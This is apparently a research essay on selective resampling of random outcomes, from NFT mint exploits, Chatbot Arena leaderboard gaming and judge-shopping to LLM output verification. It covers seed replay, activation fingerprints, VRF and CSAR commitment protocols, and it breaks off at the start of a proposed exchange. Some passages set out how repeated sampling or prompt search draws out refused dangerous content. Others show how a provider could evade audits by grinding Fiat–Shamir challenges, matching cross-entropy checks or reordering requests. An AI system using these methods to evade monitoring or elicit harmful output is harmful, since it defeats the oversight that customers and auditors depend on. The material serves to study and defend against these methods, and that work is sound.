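The attack was easy to expose because the collector boasted about it on Twitter and Ethereum's public record includes failed transactions. CryptoSlate's *Ultra-rare Meebit NFT minted via exploit sells for $765,000* takes its count of attempts from Etherscan, a website that displays that record. Counting only the tokens acquired would have missed the attack. *SoK: On the Security of Non-Fungible Tokens* (2023), a survey, suggests looking for addresses that acquire rare tokens unusually often, but this collector acquired just one.

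The Chainlink post recommends splitting such a purchase into two transactions. The buyer makes the request in the first, and the random number arrives only in the second, when it is too late to cancel. Chainlink supplies such numbers using a VRF, so the author has an interest in the advice, but separating the transactions prevents a redraw whoever supplies the number.

*Demystifying Random Number in Ethereum Smart Contract* (2023) describes an attack that works even on lotteries that draw their numbers from a verifiable random function (VRF). The player's contract compares its balance before and after the bet and reverts the transaction if it has lost money. The paper also reports many real attacks of this type on Ethereum. *Security Analysis of EOSIO Smart Contracts* (2020) describes the same weakness in gambling programs on another blockchain, which let a player keep trying until the jackpot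 comes up.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and could publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard.

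This is selection among model variants, not among outputs of one model. The variants may differ in quality, and choosing the best is ordinary product development. But each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on chance. A developer that publishes the highest of several scores is selecting for both quality and luck, so the published score is too high on average, even if all the variants are identical.

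Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena's leaderboard twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the error margins of the identical pair overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer with many attempts can exploit that noise.

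The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' summary of findings reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but their main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't come from the same simulation, since testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum. Arena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

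Most of this disagreement is about one number. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of 10 scores is on average 1.54σ above the mean, the highest of 20 is 1.87σ above it and the highest of 50 is 2.25σ above it. Each estimate therefore implies a value of σ:

| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 | 65 |
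| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| Arena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

The identical copies had error margins of roughly 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, noise alone has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. That excess is twice Arena's figure but less than half of either simulated one. It would also shrink as more votes came in. The larger gains require variants that really differ, and much of the gain is then genuine.

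Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. In November 2024 they asked the organisers why one of those models appeared in so few comparisons, and during the discussions they learned that some developers were testing several variants privately. They then collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site and counted the private models in them, but they could not see the scores that developers had discarded.

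Arena denies any secret or preferential treatment. It says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

Singh and colleagues asked for permanent publication of every score, including those of private variants, and for a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Arena planned a milder rule. If more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes remove the luck from a score, but they don't reveal how many variants the developer dropped. The programmer Simon Willison had already complained that Arena's first response didn't address the selection of variants, and that leaving scores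 unpublished hides useful information about how well developers are doing.

The provisional mark works only because Arena can measure a score again. A customer whose order has gone to supplier A can't correct that order by collecting more data.

### Refiling a lawsuit to get another judge

Many US federal courts assign each new case to a judge at random. A plaintiff who dislikes the assigned judge can often drop the case early and file it again.

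The company DataTern did this on a large scale in Massachusetts. On 7 and 8 November 2011 it filed eight patent suits against customers of the software firm MicroStrategy, and none went to Judge Stearns. A week later it filed nine more, and four went to him. DataTern then dropped all but two of the cases before other judges. On 14 December it sued MicroStrategy itself and four more customers. It marked these cases as related to one that Judge Stearns already had, and all five went to him without a random draw.

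DataTern said it had mistaken the first 17 companies it sued for independent software makers and later learned that they were reselling MicroStrategy's product. In *DataTern, Inc. v. MicroStrategy Inc. et al*, Judge Saylor found this "not entirely credible", because it did not explain why DataTern had kept all the cases before Judge Stearns and dropped nearly all the others. He concluded that the company had filed both groups of suits to get a judge it thought would favour it. The first 17 suits cost $6,800 to file, at $400 each.

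The benefit ended in July 2012, when the court randomly reassigned the main case to Judge Saylor. The penalty was small. Patently-O's *285, Claim Construction and Lessons from Fee Awards* (2018) reports that the defence asked for $590,000 in legal fees from the early phase and got nothing, because it had not separated out the costs of the judge-shopping. Those costs might have been about $59,000.

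A newer version has spread through mass lawsuits over counterfeit goods. In these "Schedule A" cases, a brand owner sues dozens or hundreds of online sellers at once and names them in a separate, often sealed, list. Judges in the Northern District of Illinois disagree about whether unrelated sellers belong in one case. Fackrell, in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A*, describes plaintiffs who draw a strict judge, drop all but one seller and sue the others in a new case, which is randomly assigned a judge again. Some do this repeatedly. She calls this "defendant pinching", after a roulette cheat in which a player reduces a bet once it is clear where the ball will land.

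In January 2026 Judge Blakey dismissed a case of this kind, brought by the amplifier maker Marshall, and barred the company from filing it again. Leydig (2026), a law firm, reports that Marshall had sued nine sellers and dropped eight after the court assigned the judge. The ruling called repeated filing against the same group a "willful abuse of the judicial process". Goldman (2026), in *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme*, doubts that this will deter anyone, since the judge imposed no other penalty. ("SAD" is his abbreviation for Schedule A defendants.)

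Some lawyers have admitted their motives. Fackrell's *Amending Schedule A* mentions a case in which the plaintiff's lawyers said they refiled because they expected the first judge to demand a larger bond. Goldman's *SAD Scheme Lawyers Sanctioned for Judge-Shopping* (2025) describes another case, in which Judge Tharp in Illinois ordered the plaintiff, Dongguan Deego, to disclose any new suit against the sellers it had dropped. The company sued ten of them in Pennsylvania without disclosing it, and the judge there granted an emergency order against them. When the sellers appeared in court, that judge sent the claims back to Illinois. The lawyers said they had chosen Pennsylvania because its court was more favourable to joint suits, so they were choosing a court and not just hoping to draw a better judge. Judge Tharp permanently dismissed the claims against the ten sellers and ordered the company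 to pay legal fees. He said such conduct is hard to detect because the defendants rarely appear.

A refiled case can be hard to spot even when it is nearly identical to the original. Goldman (2025), in *Court "Sanctions" SAD Scheme Judge Shopping*, describes a plaintiff that dropped a case and two days later filed what looked like the same complaint against the same 102 defendants. The new judge noticed but didn't explain how in the ruling.

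Some courts don't let a plaintiff draw a new judge by dropping a case and filing it again. Under *Rule 3.1* of the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, a refiled case goes back to the judge who had it first. The lawyers must disclose the earlier case on a cover sheet, and if they don't, the two judges transfer the refiled case to the first judge when they find out. Ohio's state courts have a similar provision, *Rule 36.017. Assignment of Refiled Cases*, whose commentary lists discouraging judge-shopping among its aims.

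Such a rule needs a test for whether two cases are the same. Gwin (2021), in *Luxemburg Capital LLC et al v. Fergus et al*, kept a case that shared some parties with one that another judge had dismissed two months earlier. He ruled that the new parties, claims and remedies made it a different case. Nothing in the ruling suggests judge-shopping, but a plaintiff that was shopping could make similar changes on purpose. The federal rule also covers only one court, so it would not have stopped Deego's move from Illinois to Pennsylvania. An AI provider that tied retries to the first request would likewise have to decide whether a reworded prompt was the same request.

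### Why redrawn AI verdicts would rarely come to light

Regenerating an AI system's verdict takes less effort than any of this. An employer that asks a language model to assess a job applicant can repeat the request until it gets an assessment it likes, then file only that one.

The Meebits collector left hundreds of failed transactions on a public ledger, DataTern left 17 numbered court files, and ordinary users saw Meta's private variants. The employer's discarded assessments, however, exist only in its own account and the provider's logs.

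Public reports are therefore a poor guide to how often this happens. Suppose 50 companies regenerate verdicts in this way, and each independently has a 1% chance of being exposed in a given year. The chance that none is exposed that year is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A year without reports is then only about 1.65 times as likely if no company does this as if 50 do.

Known cases from other fields show that people have the motive and the means to redraw. They can't show how often people do it, because they include only those who got caught, some of whom were careless or unusually frank. Others may be adapting. Fackrell reports that some Schedule A plaintiffs now cut a case down to one seller, wait a while and then drop that seller too. Because so many of the seller lists are sealed, she can't tell whether or how the plaintiffs refile the claims.

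## Experiments with language models

An employer can benefit from regenerating an applicant's assessment only if repeated runs of the same prompt give different verdicts. Researchers have measured this variation mostly in judges, which are language models that grade or compare other models' outputs. They wanted to know whether benchmark scores are reliable, but the same data indicate how much choice an operator would have if it resampled.

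### How often repeated runs disagree

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the reports of AI agents that had left a task incomplete. The judge decided whether each agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have covered everything. The researchers ran the judge eight times on identical input for each of 774 reports. All eight verdicts agreed for 705 reports. For the other 69 (8.9%), someone choosing among the eight could have released a minority verdict.

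A single draw differed from the majority verdict 2.3% of the time. Taking eight draws instead of one made getting a minority verdict about four times as likely. The n-fold bound allows a factor of eight, but the increase was smaller because the dissenting verdicts clustered in a few cases. In 43 of the 69 cases with split verdicts, the judge alternated between finding that the agent had failed to mention a gap and finding that it had denied the gap. The difference would matter a great deal to the agent's developer.

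Setting the temperature to 0, so that the sampler always takes the most likely token, doesn't remove the variation. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times per item at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform. On 5,000 comparisons from the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped 4.9% of the time on average, and about 40% of the time on the comparisons where they varied at all, which implies that about one comparison in eight gave more than one verdict. The flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

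Ayyagari also found that Gemini's overall ranking of ten models barely changed between runs, because flips in opposite directions cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel out if an operator picked each verdict separately. If the unstable comparisons favour each side about half the time, an operator that always kept the verdict it preferred would add about six percentage points to a model's win rate.

Models also vary in whether they comply with a request or refuse it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt with five seeds. Depending on the model, 5–12% of prompts got both outcomes at temperature 0, and 12–24% did at temperature 1. The judge that labelled the answers caused some of this variation, including at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. Grades can vary even more. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on one benchmark, Qwen 3, gave the same grade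 in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers, with 50 comparisons per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts flipped, meaning they differed from the majority for that question, but the median flip rate was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other. The rate exceeded 20% on over a quarter of questions and was zero on about three in ten. Ten draws would include at least one minority verdict 89% of the time at a 20% flip rate, but only about a third of the time at 4%. The questions were a hard test because Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality. He also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some flips may come from the order instead of the sampling.

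| Model and task | Runs per item | Items with more than one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, grading answers | 3 | 38.7% |
| Several models, complying or refusing, temperature 0 | 5 | 5–12% |
| Several models, complying or refusing, temperature 1 | 5 | 12–24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, classifying agents' reports | 8 | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing answers, temperature 0 | 10 | about 12% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, comparing similar answers, temperature 1 | 50 | 66% |
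| GPT-4o-mini, comparing similar answers, temperature 1 | 50 | 72% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the models, but in every study some cases are close and flip easily, while many others hardly flip at all. An employer could probably get a different verdict on a borderline applicant within a few draws, but might never get one on a clearly qualified applicant.

An operator can also seek a favourable verdict by changing the order in which a judge sees two answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the effects of repeated runs and answer order separately for 15 judges. On the benchmark JudgeBench, individual runs of GPT-4o-mini matched its majority verdict 93.9% of the time, but swapping the two answers changed the verdict on 38.0% of items. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 98.6% and 2.2%. With a weak judge, choosing the order can therefore help the operator more than rerunning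 the judge. A customer can prevent this by specifying the order in advance.

### Rare outputs and large numbers of draws

The number of draws matters much more for outputs that the model seldom gives. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one output sampled from it shows some behaviour. They mostly studied whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances. Many prompts had elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero, so a prompt that the model nearly always refuses will succeed if someone repeats it often enough. At 1%, the chance of at least one success in 500 draws is 99.3%.

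Someone can also try n different prompts once each. If their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which becomes the familiar 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ when all the prompts are the same. A larger set of prompts also tends to contain a better best prompt, and Jones and colleagues found that this improvement is fairly regular. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, approximately,

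−ln Q(n) = C·n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants that they fitted to the ten highest probabilities in a small test set. Suppose Q is 0.1% for 100 prompts and 1% for 1,000. The formula then predicts 4.6% for 10,000 prompts and 13% for 100,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases.

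Most of these experiments directly computed the probability of one specific text. Jones and colleagues tested complete answers by sampling 100 outputs per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 when successes were rare, for 10,000 prompts. The highest probabilities often followed the same pattern, with some noise. The models date from 2024, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to those of current models.

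Redrawing doesn't change the elicitation probability, but searching over prompts can raise it. An operator who can reword a customer's request can therefore reach rarer outputs than one who only changes the seed. However, an auditor who has the customer's original request can check whether it was reworded. An operator with access to the sampler doesn't have to rely on chance, because controlling the sampler's random numbers is enough to control the output, as You, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense*.

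### Tests that use only the outputs

A customer who doesn't know the reference probabilities can estimate them by running a trusted copy of the model, if its weights are public. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use a two-sample test to check whether answers from the service and answers from the trusted copy could have the same distribution.

Their method uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let k(x, y) count the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. If x and x′ are independent draws from the trusted copy and y and y′ are independent answers from the service, then

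MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average. This is zero if the distributions are identical. To decide whether a measured value is too large to be chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random and recomputes it.

In the supplier example, k is 1 if two names match and 0 otherwise. Two honest draws match 38.0% of the time, two selected answers, each chosen from up to ten draws, match 80.3% of the time, and an honest draw matches a selected answer 22.4% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.380 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.224 = 0.735, a difference that would be detectable with a few dozen answers. But if the company selects on only a fraction f of orders, MMD² is multiplied by f², so at f = 0.2 it falls to 4% of that value.

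Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with providers that mix two models, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They compared 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama with copies compressed to 8-bit precision. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate. For smaller models, it raised an alarm less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed copy.

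Repeating the same prompts can also alert the provider that someone is testing it. The rank-based uniformity test avoids this by sending the provider each prompt only once. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations and drew 100 outputs per prompt from a trusted copy. They scored how unusual each output's tokens were by finding each token's rank in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of the ranks.

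An honest answer is equally likely to take any rank when sorted by score with the 100 trusted answers. Over many prompts, its ranks should therefore be spread evenly, and a standard statistical test measures how far the observed ranks depart from an even spread. The procedure takes 100 calls to the service and 10,000 local draws.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with an MMD test that also used 100 calls, ten for each of ten prompts. They varied the share of altered answers from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range:

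| Undisclosed change | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B compressed to 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B compressed to 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B compressed to 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Any of the three compressed to 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Hidden prompt that disables safety refusals | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

None of these experiments included a provider that resampled selectively. In principle, both tests would catch the purchasing company if it selected on every order. A is the least likely of the three names, so answers naming A always fall in the top fifth of the ranking. About 20 in 100 answers from an honest company would fall there, compared with about 89 in 100 from the selecting company.

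However, the rank test can miss some selection because it uses only how unusual the tokens are. If a model recommended two suppliers equally often and in equally typical prose, an operator could choose between them on every order without changing the ranks, though a test on the supplier names would detect this immediately.

A positive test result also doesn't show what caused it. The MMD test flagged one public service every time because the service dropped a space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%. They did not test their own method against a provider that knows about it. An auditor who sends everyday conversations could not detect an operator that selects outputs only when handling large purchase orders.

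### Replaying the sampler with a known seed

Token-DiFR, the main test in *DiFR*, accepts little more than one answer per seed, whereas output tests accept any answer that fits the distribution. The verifier regenerates the sampling noise from the seed and measures how far each released token's score falls below that of the token that should have been chosen. It runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which typically processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them.

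Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model in nine configurations, generating up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts, or about a million tokens per configuration. Some configurations were honest but used different graphics processors or serving software. Others contained one deliberate fault, such as a wrong seed.

| Model | Tokens that match, honest set-ups | Tokens that match, wrong seed |
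|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95–100% | 85% |

The overall match rate of more than 98% therefore includes some weaker cases, all of them with the largest model. Match rates are high even with a wrong seed because most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain given what came before, so almost any seed produces them. The evidence comes from the uncertain tokens. For the two smaller models, 100–500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed reliably. For the largest, Karvonen and colleagues report that a few thousand tokens are enough to detect all the major faults, though their detailed results for a wrong seed are already nearly perfect at 300.

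It follows, though Karvonen and colleagues did not test this, that Token-DiFR can expose selective resampling only if someone other than the provider fixed the seed, since any seed the provider picked for itself will pass. If the customer fixes the seed, the purchasing company can honestly name A on only 20% of orders. To keep A's share at 89%, it would have to release A on a further 69% of all orders, where the seed gives B or C, and a verifier would find a mismatch on each. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a known seed also lets a verifier check logged requests long afterwards, but those checks too can expose selective resampling only if the provider did not pick the seed.

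At temperature 0 the verifier needs no seed, because the sampler adds no noise. Karvonen and colleagues used this fact to audit five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's outputs were close to those of the advertised model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit precision it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, although Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format that probably explains much of the difference. Such an audit covers only requests at temperature 0, so a dishonest provider could answer those honestly and resample the rest.

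Without a seed, a verifier can still use cross-entropy, the average of −ln of the probability that the trusted model gives each released token. Karvonen and colleagues passed this test with a compressed model by adjusting its temperature until its average matched the honest model's. They also mention that a provider could generate several candidates and release the one with the best score, which is selective resampling to pass the test. They think the extra computation makes this unattractive. That may be true of a provider that cheats to save computing power, but not of one that earns a commission on the answer.

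### The freedom left by rounding

The provider keeps some choice even when the customer fixes the seed, because rounding can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. Lim and Yong ran a fixed model that always takes the most likely token, and 4 of 20 repeated runs on a graphics processor still produced different text. A verifier therefore has to tolerate small numerical differences, and a provider could exploit that tolerance.

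For a one-token answer at temperature 1, the effect is easy to calculate. If the verifier accepts any gap up to δ, the provider can release A whenever A's total is within δ of the highest. This amounts to adding δ to A's total, so A's probability rises from p to

p·e^δ / (1 − p + p·e^δ).

With Llama 3.1 8B, a tolerance of 0.15 covers about 99.9% of honest tokens on all the hardware that Karvonen and colleagues tried. The purchasing company could then raise A's share from 20% to only 22.5%. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on one set-up that differed from the verifier's, covering 99.9% of honest tokens requires a tolerance of about 4, and the company could raise A's share to 93%. A verifier could still catch the company by checking many orders together, since honest gaps that large are rare, but checking any single order would be nearly useless with such a generous tolerance.

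In a long answer, changing one token can change everything after it. Suppose rounding could go either way at 1% of positions, with two possible tokens at each. A 300-token answer would contain about three such positions, and the provider could choose among roughly eight versions by re-running the request on different hardware or under a different server load. This is a rough estimate, because the measured mismatch rate covers only the cases where rounding changed a token, not all those where it could have. It suggests a grinding budget of around ten, whereas a provider that picks the seed can make as many draws as it can pay for.

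Operators can remove much of this freedom by using routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of load. On fixed hardware and software, a verifier can then require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary because providers use many kinds of hardware.

### Activation fingerprints

Some verification methods avoid the seed problem by checking the model's internal activations instead of its random choices. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues describe a fingerprint of these activations that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, whereas storing the underlying values for Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes. In their tests, the fingerprints revealed every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold misses small changes such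 as compression.

Neither result helps against selective resampling, because activations depend on the text and the model, not on the random numbers used to select each token. A provider that drew ten answers already has the correct activations for all of them, because the model computed them while generating each answer.

### Grinding an audit challenge

Lim and Yong showed that an audit relying on random spot checks can also be a target for grinding. They used the protocol described earlier, in which a worker commits to its intermediate results and then proves a random sample of chunks. Both work for TrueOpen, a company that intends to deploy the protocol.

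In an interactive audit, the auditor picks the sample after receiving the commitments. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the auditor's choice with a hash of the commitments, called the challenge. Nobody has to wait for a reply, and anyone can later recompute the hash to confirm that the worker proved the right chunks. But the worker can also compute the hash before submitting anything. If the sample includes a false chunk, the worker can change its commitments slightly and get a new sample.

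Lim and Yong carried out this attack on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They split the computation into 27 chunks. The worker always has to prove two of them, and the random sample is drawn from the other 25. The attacker invented the values passing between two neighbouring chunks, which made both chunks false. It then kept replacing those values and recomputing their commitments until the sample avoided both chunks. The attacker didn't have to run the model again, so each attempt took only about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

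With ten chunks in the sample, the chance of missing both false ones is (15/25) × (14/24) = 0.35. The audit nominally detects the fraud 65% of the time, but an attacker who can retry needs only 1/0.35 = 2.86 attempts on average. Over 200 trials per setting, the measurements agreed closely:

| Chunks in the sample | Nominal detection | Expected attempts | Measured mean | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
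| 1 | 8.0% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 1.58 | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65.0% | 2.86 | 3.00 | 16 |

Even the slowest of the ten-chunk trials would have taken only about 0.2 seconds. A larger sample helps little. An audit of 23 of the 25 chunks would nominally detect the fraud 99.7% of the time, but the attacker would need only 300 attempts on average, which would take under four seconds. Only a sample of 24 or 25 chunks would make escape impossible, and that gives up most of the savings from sampling.

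The protection is restored if the challenge comes from an outside source after the worker has fixed its commitments. Lim and Yong fixed one set of commitments and tried 2,000 different challenges of ten chunks each. The fraud went undetected in 33.9% of them, close to the predicted 35%, and the worker had no way to retry. This works only if the worker is limited to one set of commitments per request.

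The experiment grinds the audit challenge, not the model's answer, which involves no random draws in this protocol. Selective resampling carries the same danger if the randomness is derived from something the operator can vary. If a purchasing company computed its seed by hashing an order number and a nonce it chose, it could try nonces until the seed gave A. For a one-token answer, each attempt could take far less than 12.5 milliseconds, because the company could compute the logits once and rerun only the sampler. It would then not need the extra model runs or time that might otherwise reveal the resampling.

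## Protocols that commit to the sampling randomness

If the purchasing company controls any input to its seed, it can grind that input instead of the seed itself. Protocol designers have removed such choices one at a time, and in the supplier example each repair exposes another. In every version, a checker with a copy of the model can confirm that the answer follows from the seed, as Token-DiFR does. The versions differ in who or what determines the seed.

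### Committing to a seed in advance

A company that picks its own seed and reports it with the answer can try ten seeds per order and name supplier A on 89 orders in 100. Suppose customers now require the company to commit to the seed by publishing a hash of it. The seed has to be long, because a 20-bit seed has only about a million possible values, and a customer could hash them all and learn the result before ordering.

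The company must commit to a seed before it sees the order. Otherwise it can privately test seeds on the order and commit to one that gives A. But a busy company would publish its hashes in batches, say 100 each morning, and because it knows all 100 seeds, it can save the ones that lead to A for the largest orders. If customers insist that it use the seeds in the published sequence, it can still choose which order to handle next.

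It can also change the prompt. The customer writes the order, but the company usually adds instructions and a list of suppliers. Suppose the list numbers the suppliers and the model answers with a number. The seed then assigns noise to the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the company decides which supplier gets which number. With the noise from seed 1 in the earlier example, and assuming that the model's preferences don't depend on the listing, two listings give different winners:

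| Option | Noise, seed 1 | First listing | Total | Second listing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | A | −1.522 | B | −0.606 |
| 2 | 1.031 | B | **0.338** | A | **−0.578** |
| 3 | 0.514 | C | −0.690 | C | −0.690 |

The three options can be listed in six orders. The option with the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ wins, where the Eᵢ are the exponential waiting times behind the noise. So A beats C if C's waiting time is more than 1.5 times A's, and beats B if B's is more than 2.5 times A's. The company does best by choosing the order that gives A the shortest waiting time and B the longest. A then wins with probability 0.7, even though the company has committed to a single seed and uses it honestly.

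### Deriving the seed from the request

A verifiable random function (VRF) ties the seed to the prompt. The company publishes a public key and uses the matching secret key to compute the seed from the full text of the request. Each request then has only one valid seed, even if the company generated the key dishonestly. Changing the listing now changes the seed, so the company can no longer fit the prompt to noise it already knows. It can still try several prompts and get a fresh draw from each. To prevent this, the customer has to sign the exact prompt, including any text the company adds.

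Identical requests also get identical seeds, so each request needs a number to distinguish it. If the company assigns the numbers, it can try ten of them and again have ten draws to choose from.

The company can also choose its key freely. If it can predict the exact wording of a recurring order, it can generate keys until one gives A, which takes five tries on average. Finding one key that gives the result it wants for ten such orders takes about 5¹⁰, or 9.8 million, tries. This is still feasible because the company needs to do it only once, and it can search again whenever it replaces its key.

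Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, object to VRFs on more general grounds. Once the owner publishes the public key, every input has a fixed output. That output is unpredictable only if the owner keeps the secret key private and doesn't collude with whoever chooses the input. Even if the owner is honest, someone who influences the input can ask for the outputs of many candidates and submit the candidate with the best one. For example, a clerk at the customer's firm who shares in A's commission could ask the company to evaluate ten wordings of an order, then sign one that gives A.

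### CSAR: a chain of random numbers with proofs

CSAR adds randomness after the owner has fixed the key, so the owner cannot pick a key that gives favourable outputs. Backes and colleagues built it as an extension of PeerReview so that witnesses could audit a node's random choices without learning its future ones.

Each node first picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, n. Anyone can cube a number modulo n (cube it and keep the remainder after dividing by n), but finding a cube root modulo n is believed to be infeasible without the primes. The node also publishes the cube roots of several hash values to show that every number has exactly one cube root modulo n. If numbers had several, the node could choose among them at each step.

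The node and its witnesses then jointly toss a coin, much as participants did in the first version of Ouroboros. They exchange signed hashes of random values, then reveal the values and combine them. Because the node published n before the toss, it can't look for a modulus that suits the result.

A hash of the node's name and the coin toss gives the starting value s₀. The node then computes a chain in which each value is the cube root of the one before:

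sᵢ = ∛sᵢ₋₁ (mod n).

For example, let n = 5 × 11 = 55 and s₀ = 8. Modulo 55, the cube root of 8 is 2, the cube root of 2 is 18 (because 18³ = 5,832 = 106 × 55 + 2), and the cube root of 18 is 17. The chain is 8, 2, 18, 17. An auditor who already has 18 checks 17 by cubing it. Anyone could find the next value by trial and error with a modulus this small, but a real modulus has hundreds of digits.

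Neighbouring values in the chain are too closely related to serve as random numbers. The node therefore uses

rᵢ = H(node, i, sᵢ),

where H is a hash function. At regular intervals, set by a parameter t₁, it also hashes the current value before taking the next root, which the security proof requires. To verify rᵢ, an auditor cubes sᵢ, compares the result with the previous value (or with its hash, at the steps where the node hashed first) and recomputes rᵢ. A node that uses any other number fails the check.

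Cube roots are slow to compute. With a 1,024-bit modulus, Backes and colleagues needed about 1,200 microseconds per random number on a 2.5 GHz processor. Cubing is much faster, so they computed the last value in each block of 100 directly and worked backwards to the other 99 by cubing. This reduced the average to 19 microseconds per number, and verification took about 6. The node had to disclose only about 10 bits per number. Cryptographers now consider 1,024 bits too short, and longer moduli require more computation, but a purchasing agent needs only one such number per answer, as a seed, so the added computation would be negligible compared with running the model.

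Backes and colleagues also tested CSAR on a web server that billed its five clients by sampling stored files at random. Clients who could predict the samples could remove their files to avoid the charge. CSAR prevented this and increased the server's log by 0.3% and the data sent to auditors by 4.2%.

### Reordering and inserting requests

CSAR hides future values from everyone except the node that computes them. Backes and colleagues list this as an imperfection, because a dishonest node can calculate its own random numbers in advance. The danger came from the clients in the billing example, but it comes from the company in the supplier example.

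Suppose ten orders are waiting, two of them large, and the next ten values lead to B, C, A, B, B, C, B, A, C, B. The company handles the large orders third and eighth. Both go to A, whose share is still two orders in ten. With 100 waiting orders, ten of them large, the company could earn about 1,100 in commission instead of 380. It earned the same 1,100 in the earlier example by redrawing in secret while keeping A's share at 20%, but here it makes no extra draws and every value passes verification.

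If a large order arrives alone, the company can insert small orders of its own to use up the unwanted values. On average, it needs four before a value that gives A comes up. Backes and colleagues describe a similar trick in distributed storage, where a node that predicts the system will pick it next can submit a tiny dummy object to avoid storing a large one. CSAR stops nodes from predicting one another's choices, but that would not stop the company, which is predicting its own.

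Backes and colleagues considered a faster variant in which each CSAR value seeds an ordinary generator that the node uses until the next audit. A node that disliked the generator's next number could get a different one by postponing the action until after the audit, when the generator would have a new seed. They warn that this matters most when a single random value decides something important, such as whether a payment is made.

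If the company has to hash a fresh nonce from the customer together with sᵢ, it can't compute the result before the nonce arrives. But if the nonce arrives with the order, the company can test a large order in each of the next ten positions and has an 89% chance that at least one gives A. The company must therefore assign the position before it sees the nonce.

### A contribution from each side

An exchange that fixes these choices in the right sequence could work as follows:

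1. The customer sends the order.
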